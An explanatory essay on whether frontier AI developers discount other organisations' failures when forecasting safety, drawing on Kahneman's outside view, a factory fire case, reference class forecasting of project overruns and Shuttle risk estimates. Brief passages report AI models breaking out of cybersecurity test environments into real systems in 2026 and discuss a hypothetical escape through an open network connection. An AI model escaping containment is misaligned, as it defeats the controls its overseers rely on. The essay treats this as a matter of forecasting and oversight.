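# Do AI developers discount outside evidence when they forecast the safety of their own projects?

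## Inside views, outside views and what counts as resistance

People can forecast how a project will turn out from its own plan and progress, or from what happened to similar projects elsewhere. Those who run projects tend to trust the plan and neglect what happened elsewhere, a habit psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Companies that build advanced AI systems face the same choice when they predict how safe a system will be, how well they have contained a test, or when a protection will be ready. Whether they discount other organisations' experience, and whether they are right to, is partly a question about AI and partly an older one about forecasting. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from a project to write a textbook in Israel.

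### The textbook team

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team for Israel's Ministry of Education on a high-school curriculum and textbook about judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a syllabus outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

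Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how much longer other teams building a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how his own team compared, and Fox said it was slightly below average. Fox's own written estimate had been close to everyone else's.

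The team carried on anyway and finished the textbook eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. An *inside view* is a forecast based on the plan and details of the project itself. The team took this view when it extrapolated from the number of chapters it meant to write and the time the first two had taken. An *outside view* is a forecast based on the results of similar past projects. Those projects are the *reference class*, which here was the curriculum teams that Fox could remember. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Here, 40 percent of the teams gave up.

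Fox's figures are bleaker than "seven to ten years" suggests. Of ten such teams, four never finish, so half the teams have a book only once five of the other six are done. If those six finish at evenly spread times between seven and ten years, that takes about nine and a half years. None of the teams finishes in close to two years.

The inside view went wrong for ordinary reasons. The team wrote the early chapters, which were the easy ones, while its commitment was at its peak. Divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies followed. Nobody could have listed these in advance, and each was improbable, but a project that faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance of happening, has only a 36 percent chance of escaping them all.

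The story is weak evidence that outside views are accurate. The base rate came from one man's memory of an unstated number of teams, and Kahneman calls its close match with the eventual eight years a fluke. The story is more useful as an example of how people treat outside evidence. Fox knew the relevant history but didn't use it until somebody asked. In the fuller account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, reproduced in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a roomful of people with expertise in forecasting then heard the figures. None of them argued or questioned whether the figures applied to their team, but they stopped discussing the forecast. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) traces such errors to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

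The term "outside view" has since spread beyond this meaning. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, lists uses he had heard in conversation, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he objected that the rest gained credibility from the reputation of reference classes. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a word. Another reader defended the broad sense, arguing that it helps to know whether an argument relies on patterns (outside reasoning) or mechanisms (inside reasoning).

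The narrow sense is more useful for judging a company's safety claims because other people can inspect a reference class. They can list the cases, count the failures and dispute whether a case belongs. Kokotajlo also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which involve fewer cases and looser similarities. A single accident at a rival company is an analogy in this sense. It can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought of, but people can't estimate a failure rate from it without also counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

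### The forecasts AI developers make

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A *safety forecast* is a stated or implied estimate of how likely a system or process is to fail, or of when a safeguard will be ready. Frontier developers make such estimates, though they rarely call them forecasts.

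| Form | What it is | The forecast in it | An outside record to set beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | A company's account of the dangers its models pose and the protections in place | Serious harm from these models is unlikely | Incidents at other developers with similar models and protections |
| System card | A document published with a new model, describing tests and their results | The model will behave in use much as it did in testing | How often earlier models behaved worse after release |
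| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The argument covers every likely route to failure | Accidents in systems that had a safety case |
| Statement that a test is sealed off | An assurance that a model under test cannot reach the internet or real systems | The model will stay inside | Escapes from other tests, set against the number of tests |
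| Date for a safeguard | A commitment to have a protection ready by a certain time | It will be ready then | How late similar commitments ran |

These forms differ in how easily events can prove them wrong. A forecast that a safeguard will exist by a certain date can be checked on that date. If a developer calls an outcome "unlikely" without giving a number, almost no single result can prove the forecast wrong. An engineer who writes that a test is sealed off is describing equipment and may not think of the statement as a prediction, but one wrong network setting is enough to make it false. Companies learned this in 2026, when AI models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

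### Four ways to arrive at the same silence

A developer might publish a forecast that takes no account of a rival's accident for several reasons. The simplest is that nobody looked, or that somebody knew about the accident but, like Fox, never made the connection. Staff may also have looked and explained the accident away. Or they may have taken it seriously in private but published a more optimistic figure to win approval, money or time. This is called *strategic misrepresentation*, and people often suspect it in the budgets of large construction projects. Finally, staff may have had a good reason to think that the accident did not apply to them.

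All four can look the same to an outsider, but they call for different responses. A well-placed question corrects neglect but not misrepresentation, because people who misrepresent the evidence already know the answer. A developer with a good reason to discount outside evidence doesn't need correcting.

Explaining away another organisation's accident comes closest to what people mean by resistance to outside evidence. In *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), Cook and Woods use the title phrase for dismissing an accident elsewhere by pointing to differences that do not bear on its cause. They treat such dismissal as a barrier to learning that affects even very good organisations. Their main example is a chemical fire in the clean room of a large factory making high-technology products, which Woods, Dekker, Cook and colleagues describe at length in *Behind Human Error* (2010).

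The fire broke out while workers were maintaining a processing machine. Automatic systems put it out and nobody was hurt, though the cost may have exceeded a million dollars. Investigators found in the company's files that a very similar fire had occurred earlier that year at one of its plants in another country. The formal report on that fire had been slow and incomplete, so the company resolved to circulate reports faster. But the relevant people at the plant had heard all about the overseas fire through informal channels as soon as it happened. They had reviewed it and noted that the other plant was outside the United States, had a slightly different model of the machine, and used different systems for containing fires. They concluded that it "couldn't happen here" and began no wider review of hazards.

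Local workers' own explanation was that the people at the other plant were less skilled and less careful, and were not Americans. After the local fire, workers on other shifts similarly blamed a lack of skill on the shift that had the fire, and other departments saw little in it that applied to them. Woods and colleagues found no evidence of such a gap in skill, and one of the workers involved was among the better ones.

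This happened at a company that had an excellent safety record and spent heavily on maintaining it. The authors suspect that success had made people less alert to danger, because fires with this chemical had become so rare that many operators had never seen one, and the older workers who remembered them had moved into management.

### The broken leg

Woods and colleagues conclude from the case that people should not discard an event just because it looks different on the surface. They add that all events are unique at some level of analysis and share patterns at others. This is sound advice against complacency, but it sets no limit. If every accident has a lesson for everyone, no difference can justify setting one aside, yet some differences plainly do.

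The best-known example of a difference that does comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions about people they knew with predictions made by formula from the statistics of past cases. Some psychologists rejected the formulas on principle. Meehl quotes Gordon Allport, who thought it a fatal error to infer that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of such delinquents do. Meehl defended the inference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal in the *Journal of Clinical Psychology*, concludes that his verdict in favour of statistical prediction has stood up extremely well, and that nobody has much improved on his defence of applying group figures to single cases.

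Meehl still allowed for an exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor says he has just broken his leg, a sensible forecaster would drop the formula. This literature calls a specific fact that rightly overrides a base rate a *broken leg*.

Probability theory shows why this fact has such an effect and most facts don't. A forecaster can update a base rate by writing it as odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the fact is among cases where the event happened divided by how common it is among cases where it didn't. A 90 percent chance of a cinema visit is odds of 9 to 1. If a freshly broken leg is, say, 200 times as common on nights when such people stay at home as on nights when they go, it lowers the odds to 9 to 200, or a chance of about 4 percent. A factory's being in the United States doesn't change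 the base rate if it is equally common among plants that have such fires and plants that don't, because the ratio is then 1.

Most real differences fall between these extremes and should move a forecast part of the way. Kahneman describes the base rate as an anchor for such adjustments. For example, a guess at the height of an unknown New York woman should start from the city's average and rise if we learn that her son is the starting center of his basketball team. *Reference class forecasting* applies this idea by placing a project in the distribution of results for its reference class and then adjusting the forecast. Kahneman's last question to Fox, about how the team's skills and resources compared, was in effect a search for a broken leg. Fox found none, and if anything the comparison made the forecast slightly worse.

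### A test for relevant differences

A claimed difference is a good reason to discount another party's failure if it bears on the cause of that failure and someone has checked that the difference is real.

The fire shows why both are necessary. The containment systems did differ, but containment affects how far a fire spreads, not whether one starts. Greater skill would have been relevant to the cause, but nobody had verified that it existed. The slightly different machine might have mattered, but somebody would have had to compare the two models at the point where the overseas fire began to find out. Later reviews found two faults that don't depend on which country the factory is in. The company's own investigation of the local fire found that the chemical lines were labelled outside the machine but not inside it, where the maintenance took place. A broader review, which outside researchers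 helped to conduct, found a two-person safety rule that the job made impossible to follow at critical moments.

Whether a difference between projects is relevant depends on the forecast. Better fire containment is a fair reason to expect less damage, but not fewer fires. Similarly, suppose one company's AI model got out of a test because an engineer had left a network connection open, and a second company replies that its own model is better behaved. That may affect what the model would do with an open connection, but it doesn't show that the connection is closed. If the second company can report that its staff tried to reach the internet from inside the test machine and failed, it has identified and checked a difference that bears on the cause of the escape.

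The test is hard to apply when the cause of a failure is unknown, and companies do not always publish the full causes. One response is to keep the base rate until somebody shows a relevant difference, since otherwise any developer could dismiss it when the cause is unknown. But a developer can fairly reply that, without a cause, nobody knows whether the accident belongs in its reference class either. A wider class, such as escapes from tests for any reason, avoids this problem but gives a rougher estimate.

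Knowing how things ended also distorts judgments of earlier decisions, as Woods and colleagues warn. The factory's dismissal of the overseas fire became a case study because a second fire followed. Staff at other plants may have dismissed it just as casually and never had a fire, and nobody would have written about them. A fair judgment has to rest on what people knew when they gave their reasons.

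For AI developers even that is hard to establish. Kahneman was in the room with his team, and Cook and Woods visited the factory and interviewed the people involved. Outsiders who study AI companies work mostly from public documents, which show what a developer wrote and did but seldom what its staff believed. If a system card omits a rival's accident, the company may never have heard of it or may have quietly fixed the same fault, and the omission doesn't show which. Other records can help. A change to a test set-up soon after a rival's disclosure suggests that somebody took the news seriously, and internal messages released in a lawsuit may reveal a gloomier estimate than the published one. Without such records, outsiders can rarely prove misrepresentation, but they can still examine any reason a developer gave publicly for setting a case aside.

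## Cost and schedule overruns in infrastructure and IT projects

Fox was the only member of Kahneman's team who knew how other textbook projects had gone, but most people who misjudge a deadline have missed deadlines before. Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for underestimating a task's time or cost while knowing that similar tasks overran. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) investigated why people do this in five experiments with university students, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*.

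### Students and their deadlines

The researchers telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The average forecast was 33.9 days, and the average thesis took 55.5. Those averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their own date. The researchers had also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, and about half the students missed that date too.

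Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so they predicted their relative times fairly well, but their estimates were too short on average. An outside record can correct that kind of error. Anyone who knew that such theses take about 1.6 times as long as students expect could have multiplied every estimate by 1.6.

In another experiment, 78 students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 3 percent about possible obstacles, 1 percent about past problems and 1 percent about other people's experience. The researchers then asked each student to explain one occasion when they had missed their own forecast and one when a friend had missed theirs. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary, and more specific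 to the task, than their reasons for a friend's.

Buehler and his co-authors give the example of an academic who blames an unfinished weekend's work on visiting in-laws. The in-laws will be away next weekend, so the academic expects to finish. This is distancing through differencing, applied to one's own past instead of another factory's fire. Such explanations are often true, as this one is, which makes them hard to dispute. But the boiler may break next weekend, so the useful record is how often anything interrupts a weekend's work.

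A further experiment tested a remedy on 123 students, who had a one-hour computer exercise to finish by a deadline one or two weeks away. One group predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. The rest recalled this too, and also worked out what date the habit implied for this exercise and described a plausible way they could finish on that date.

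| | Prediction only | Recalled the past | Recalled the past and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (days) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Average result (days) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the forecast time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, early or late (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made little difference, even though these students had just written down that they typically finish about a day before the deadline. Linking the past to the task removed the optimism but didn't make the forecasts more accurate, because the students now missed by as much as before but in both directions. Removing the optimism greatly helps an organisation that funds hundreds of projects, because its errors then cancel out, but it does little for a single student.

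The students would also have been wrong if they had simply predicted from their own history. They usually finished a day before the deadline and this time finished earlier, so some optimism was justified, but they were too optimistic. In the last experiment, other students predicted when they would finish. These observers relied more on the past record and expected the work to take longer than it did, so outside critics of a project may be biased toward pessimism.

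### Overruns by type of project

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, began collecting data on construction costs in the 1990s. In his first database, 86 percent of the 258 transport projects went over budget. Rail projects cost 45 percent more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34 percent and roads 20 percent. By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the database held more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. Friedemann reproduces many of the book's figures in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Average cost overruns range from 1 percent for solar power to 238 percent for nuclear waste storage. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the final decision to go ahead and leaves out inflation, so they would be larger if measured from the first public estimate.

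Overruns are spread unevenly across projects, which the averages don't show. The table covers projects that cost at least 50 percent more than planned, which Flyvbjerg calls the tail. The last column is the share of projects in the tail multiplied by their average overrun.

| Project type | Share of projects in the tail | Average overrun in the tail | What the tail adds to the average for the type |
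|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 76% | 200% | 152 points |
| Nuclear power | 55% | 204% | 112 points |
| IT | 18% | 447% | 80 points |

The average cost overrun for nuclear power projects is 120 percent, and 112 of those percentage points come from projects in the tail of the distribution, where overruns are largest. This concentration makes little difference to someone forecasting the cost of an Olympics, because most Games fall in the tail. Forecasters of IT projects are more easily misled, because more than four in five of those projects fall outside it.

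*Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) used an older and smaller sample of 1,471 IT projects. It reported an average cost overrun of 27 percent, with one project in six averaging 200 percent. Those figures imply that the other five sixths came in about 8 percent under budget on average. A manager who runs five such projects has a 40 percent chance of seeing none of the large overruns, and could then reasonably conclude from experience that IT budgets are slightly higher than they need to be.

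The same thing happens inside a single project. In one software project described in slides from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, the developers overestimated more than half of the tasks, but their total estimate was still 15 percent too low because a few tasks ran far over their estimates.

Flyvbjerg (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that IT overruns follow a power law, which means that doubling the size of the overrun always divides the number of projects that reach it by the same factor. That factor is 2^α, where α is called the tail parameter. If α is 2, a quarter as many projects reach each doubled level and each does twice the damage, so each doubling adds half as much to the average as the one before, and the average settles. If α is 1, half as many projects do twice the damage, so each doubling adds the same amount to the average, and the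 average never settles.

Statisticians say that the mean is infinite in such a case. Real projects have finite costs because they are eventually cancelled if costs keep rising, but the recorded average jumps whenever a new worst case arrives. A planner who budgets by the average therefore assumes that the worst case so far will remain the worst. A city building its only metro line has a further reason to look past the average, because it can't offset an expensive project with cheap ones as a government with a hundred projects can.

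### How reference class forecasting works

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to use such records in 1979, and planners first applied it to a large project in 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. A later forecast, for Switzerland's planned nuclear waste store, shows the steps clearly. Swiss nuclear operators pay into state-controlled funds based on the store's estimated cost. If the estimate is too low, the public will probably pay the difference, because the operators may no longer exist when the money is due. The Schweizerische Energie-Stiftung, a foundation that had already called for a larger safety margin, commissioned the independent forecast from Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who published it in 2018 as *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*.

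They began by choosing the reference class. The Swiss design had no adequate precedent, so they gathered cost records from three related kinds of project: 22 other nuclear waste stores, 194 new nuclear power stations and 31 underground mines. The median overrun was 40 percent for stores of high-level waste, 73 percent for stores of less radioactive waste and 68 percent for power stations, and the overruns in these three groups did not differ significantly. Mines had lower overruns, with a median of zero for the deepest ones, and the team left them out, leaving a class of 216 nuclear projects.

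Next they plotted the share of the 216 projects with overruns at or below each level. Half overran by 67 percent or less, and four fifths by 202 percent or less. The largest overrun was 1,900 percent.

Whoever will bear the cost then decides what chance of overrun to accept. For that chance, the curve gives the *uplift*, which is the percentage to add to the estimate.

| Acceptable chance of exceeding the new budget | Uplift |
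|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 202% |
| 10% | 281% |
| 5% | 427% |

Budzier and colleagues estimated that a budget of about 14 billion Swiss francs would have an even chance of being enough, and that a budget of about 25 billion would have an 80 percent chance. The government's own figure was 12 billion. Their two totals both imply a starting estimate of roughly 8.3 billion, so the government's figure presumably already included some allowance for risk.

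The last step is to ask whether the project is more or less risky than its class. Budzier and colleagues assumed it was neither. They warn that any adjustment needs hard evidence, because otherwise it brings the optimism back. The test for a claimed difference in the factory fire requires much the same.

Reference class forecasting has a large advantage over a list of risks because the costs of finished projects already include mishaps that nobody foresaw. But the forecast depends heavily on the choice of class. If the team had used deep mines alone, the uplift for an even chance of staying within budget would have been zero. The tests that justified leaving mines out also justified grouping waste stores with power stations, but the evidence for that grouping is thinner. With only 11 stores of each kind, a test can miss a real difference between medians of 40 and 73 percent. Power stations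 make up nine tenths of the final class, so a forecast for a deep underground store is based mostly on reactors and not at all on underground excavations.

### Managers who call their project unique

Many managers would answer that nothing in the database resembles their project. Psychologists call people's tendency to see themselves as more unusual than they are *uniqueness bias*, and Flyvbjerg applies the term to how managers see their projects. The Project Management Institute, the profession's largest body, encourages this belief by defining a project partly as work that creates something unique. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much harm the belief does.

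The researchers approached 365 organisations, and 34 supplied records for 1,365 completed IT projects. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 recent ones, with budgets from $77,000 to $4.5 billion. Each leader rated from one to ten how far they agreed that the project was "unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects". A ten meant that the team, suppliers and clients all saw the project as one of a kind.

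Among the 167 projects with usable cost data, each extra point on the scale went with about five percentage points of extra overrun, with a margin of error from about one to nine. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale is 45 percentage points. The researchers also estimated the chance of an extreme overrun, defined as 76 percent or more, using a fitted curve that rises from 1 percent for projects with the lowest rating to 37 percent for those with the highest. They found no link between the ratings and delays or the benefits that projects delivered, though only 38 projects had usable data on benefits.

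The leaders gave these ratings after their projects had finished, when they knew the results, and a leader whose budget has tripled has a good reason to remember the project as unlike any other. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors acknowledge that their statistics can't rule this out. They argue that the belief that a project was unique came before the overrun, partly because the ratings were also associated with technical features such as unknowns in the design and complex processing. But the descriptions of those features come from the same interviews, so hindsight could have affected them too. Another possible explanation is that some projects really were harder, and the difficulty caused both the overrun and the high rating. The researchers reply that such features explained nothing about extreme overruns once they had accounted for the ratings, but one model in their appendix links unknowns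 in the design directly to extreme overruns.

Uniqueness was one of 36 characteristics that the interviewers asked about, and with that many, about two will pass the usual test of significance by luck alone. After a correction for this, the link between uniqueness and extreme overruns remains significant, though only just, but the figure of five points per rating does not. No correction is necessary if the researchers singled out uniqueness before they looked at the data, as they indicate.

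The researchers also claim that perceived and actual uniqueness are unrelated. They looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or higher, and for every one they found an earlier or simultaneous project of similar scope in the same organisation or industry. Five of the 59 were regulatory projects at banks that had carried out similar ones before, while every other bank in the same jurisdiction was working on the same rules. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a shorter account of the same research by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, gives the number of projects searched as 6,219.

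That is good evidence that managers call projects unique too readily, but it doesn't establish that the ratings are unrelated to how unusual the projects were. Nobody checked the 160 projects with lower ratings, and the check recorded only whether a project had a precedent. If every project has at least one, that measure doesn't vary and can't correlate with the ratings. Counting close precedents might have shown that highly rated projects had fewer.

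In one example, a logistics company's chief information officer learned that one of his managers had given a project a ten. The project was to install a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, and the company had already installed that package for clients in nearly 1,000 other places. The manager explained that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before and that he couldn't find local developers who knew it. The officer told him to fly to headquarters and consult the in-house experts, and sent him developers who had the experience. The manager was wrong that his project had no precedent, but the shortage of local developers was a real difference, and one that directly affects cost. It was a reason to expect more trouble than at the other sites, and the officer responded by removing it.

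Flyvbjerg recounts that in 2004 a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power stations. He said he couldn't help because hardly anyone had done it. But the official had noticed that consultants put the cost risk of this work below that of ordinary roads and railways, which people have built for generations. The official proposed using Flyvbjerg's transport figures as a minimum for the cost risk, charging the nuclear industry accordingly and revising the charge as experience accumulated. Sweden adopted the approach. It required only a good reason to think that dismantling nuclear plants was at least as risky as building roads and railways, even if the two kinds of work were otherwise different.

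### When a whole field is different

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and three co-authors published *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* in 2025, a year after telling managers to stop using the word "unique". It compares IT with 22 other types of project and rejects the hypothesis that IT is no different from the rest. IT cost overruns have the fattest tail, and IT is the only type with a tail parameter at or below 1, which means that the average overrun does not settle on a stable value as more projects are added.

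Percival, who writes a newsletter about government IT, reports figures from a comparison of 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. Of the IT projects, 41 percent went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. About 18 percent of the IT projects went over by more than 50 percent, and the average overrun in that group was 453 percent. The tail parameter for IT is 0.92, slightly below the mathematical boundary of 1. A planner wouldn't notice such a sharp boundary in practice, but the size of the tail doesn't depend on it.

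An IT manager who says that figures from bridges and roads don't apply to software is therefore right. The manager usually then goes back to the project's own plan, but the comparison doesn't justify doing that. IT projects did worse in the comparison, which argues for a larger allowance than bridge builders make. People tend to offer a difference as a reason for confidence, as the staff did after the overseas factory fire. But a difference can raise or lower the risk, so it has to be measured before it can justify confidence.

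Nobody knows why IT projects do worse. The researchers considered the field's youth, the invisibility of software, unclear goals and resistance from users, but their data neither prove nor rule out any of these. They also suggest two causes of their own, custom-made design and hasty decisions. A project built from standard parts may need a smaller allowance for overruns than other IT projects, but only if custom design is a cause, which is not yet known.

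### Does the method work?

Most of the evidence that reference class forecasting works reaches readers through people who developed the method or sell forecasts made with it. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) refer to a dozen favourable independent evaluations. They cite nine works there, but three are from Batselier's research and two from Liu's, so they come from fewer than nine separate teams. The evaluation they quote, by Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), used data from real construction projects and concluded that the method performed best for both cost and time.

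Flyvbjerg and his 13 co-authors were replying to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had called their findings myths and "fake news", and the reply was about as harsh. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an overrun. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure from the budget when contracts are signed, which usually gives smaller figures. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors measure from the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. Both choices are legitimate for their own purposes, but percentages based on one can't be compared with percentages based on the other.

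Choices about data can matter just as much. The critics cite the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which concluded that most of the country's transport projects came in close to their announced costs. In the 51 projects for which the institute collected the data itself, 65 percent went over budget, by 52 percent on average. In a larger set from a consultancy, 34 percent went over budget, but the institute had removed 56 extreme cases from its 542 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that removing these cases is like designing for earthquakes without counting the biggest ones. They add that an earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have the stronger case on how common overruns are in large transport projects.

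Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are more convincing when they say that estimates improve as information accumulates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to a gambler who thinks that a detailed understanding of roulette will beat the casino's odds, but they accept elsewhere in the same reply that estimates typically become more accurate as a project nears completion. Budzier and colleagues used the latest project estimate in place of the final cost for three waste stores that were unfinished but at least 75 percent complete. Forecasters therefore have to judge when a project's own details become informative enough to outweigh the record of past projects. At the decision to build, the record deserves more weight because most of the surprises are still ahead.

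The Edinburgh tram shows how hard it is to judge reference class forecasting from one case. The planners used a forecast that gave the project an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, but the tram went over. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui count this as a failure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, some of whom had built the reference class, reply that the forecast allowed a 20 percent chance of an overrun and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. Both points are fair, but the first could be made about any single overrun. A proper test would collect many such forecasts and check whether about a fifth of the projects went over budget.

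Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also call adding a lump sum for all uncertainties a gross simplification. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that it simplifies but say it does better on average than the alternatives. The student experiments suggest that this defence has a limit, because an adjustment can remove the bias from a set of forecasts and still leave each one about as inaccurate as before. It corrects the total for a government's whole programme but doesn't help the manager of a particular tunnel find out what will go wrong.

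### Optimism or misrepresentation

The two sides also disagree about why estimates are too low. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge these problems but say planners should expect them by now. They argue that if the errors were honest mistakes, costs would fall below the estimate about as often as above it. In their transport data, costs exceeded estimates so often that chance would produce the pattern less than one time in a thousand.

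That is strong evidence of bias, but honest optimists and people who shade their figures to win approval would produce the same pattern. Selection could also produce some of the pattern without optimism or shading. Suppose that five cities honestly estimate the cost of a tunnel, with errors in both directions, and the government funds the one that looks cheapest. The winning estimate will tend to be too low, so finished tunnels will show overruns even though nobody was biased.

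The best evidence of *strategic misrepresentation* comes from people who admitted to it. In the 1980s, the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American transport forecasters. One said he had repeatedly raised his passenger forecasts and lowered his cost estimates to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the line cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors later heard similar accounts, including from a planner who said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Such interviews show that misrepresentation happens. But forecasters who were merely optimistic have nothing to admit, so interviews can't establish what share of the overruns misrepresentation explains.

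There is also good evidence that some forecasters are honestly optimistic. The students gained nothing by predicting an early finish. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues told half of them that their forecasts would be checked against the results, and these students were as optimistic as the rest. On average they were about 74 percent sure of finishing their academic work on time, but they finished 37 percent of it on time.

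Honest mistakes and deliberate misrepresentation can be hard to tell apart. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, people underestimate how long a task will take partly because it is pleasant to expect an easy one. In existing experiments, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly made it worse, which fits that idea. Because these beliefs respond to payment, they are not purely mistakes in reasoning, but they are not lies either. In the uniqueness study, leaders who rated their project as highly unique were also somewhat more likely to say that its first plan had reflected political intent instead of the most likely outcome. Some of them may have first called the project unique to raise money for it and later come to believe it.

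Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard delusion and deception as complementary explanations. A reference class can correct delusion, but someone who needs a low figure can choose a class that produces one or drop the method. It helps if the people who choose the class don't depend on the project going ahead, but outsiders have interests too. Before the work began, the foundation that paid for the Swiss forecast already wanted a higher estimate.

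### From costs to accidents

The record of overruns in infrastructure and IT projects is fairly direct evidence about AI developers' promises to finish a safeguard by a certain date, because those promises are schedule forecasts. It is less direct evidence about their forecasts that a system won't cause an accident.

Budzier and colleagues could learn something about overruns from each of their 216 nuclear projects, because every finished project has a final cost. Accidents are rare, though. If each of 216 projects had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, there would be an 81 percent chance of seeing none. If the risk were five times as high, that chance would still be 34 percent. A record large enough for setting a budget can therefore be too small to distinguish a fairly safe industry from a much more dangerous one. A record used to estimate accident risk also has to include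 *exposure*, the number of occasions on which an accident could have happened, because one project may involve ten risky operations and another ten thousand.

People who picture a project going to plan when they estimate its cost may well picture the same thing when they estimate its safety, and they may face similar pressure to please whoever approves it. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that developers' safety forecasts are too favourable, but we can't use a cost uplift to work out by how much. A 67 percent uplift for the cost of reactors, for example, doesn't mean that their operators understate the chance of an accident by 67 percent.

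The remedies also differ. A government that learns its budget is probably too low can set aside more money, which will help whatever the cause of the overrun. Tripling an accident estimate does not make the system any safer, because someone still has to find out what might fail and change it.

Such changes also make old accident records harder to use. Budzier and colleagues found no decline in the cost risk of nuclear power stations over several decades, so they could include early stations in their reference class. But after an accident, engineers often replace the part that failed. Counting the accident then overstates the risk from that part, and may provide very little information about the risk from its replacement.

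## Accident estimates for the Space Shuttle and for flu laboratories

Rockets have failed often enough that past launches help predict the risk of the next one. NASA's managers set this record aside when they judged the safety of the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that carried crews into orbit from 1981 to 2011. On 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

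The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

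Engineers disagreed about the risk of failure in the main engines alone. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable, and NASA's managers again gave 1 in 100,000. Feynman worked from the engines' test record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three failures came in the second half, so the engines were improving. He allowed for one more unforeseen failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before adding the faults that engineers knew about and hadn't fixed.

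### The record of earlier rockets

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each Shuttle. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied earlier solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights, when engineers find and fix design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection, but not to 1 in 1,000. These rates are per rocket, so having two boosters doubles the risk per flight.

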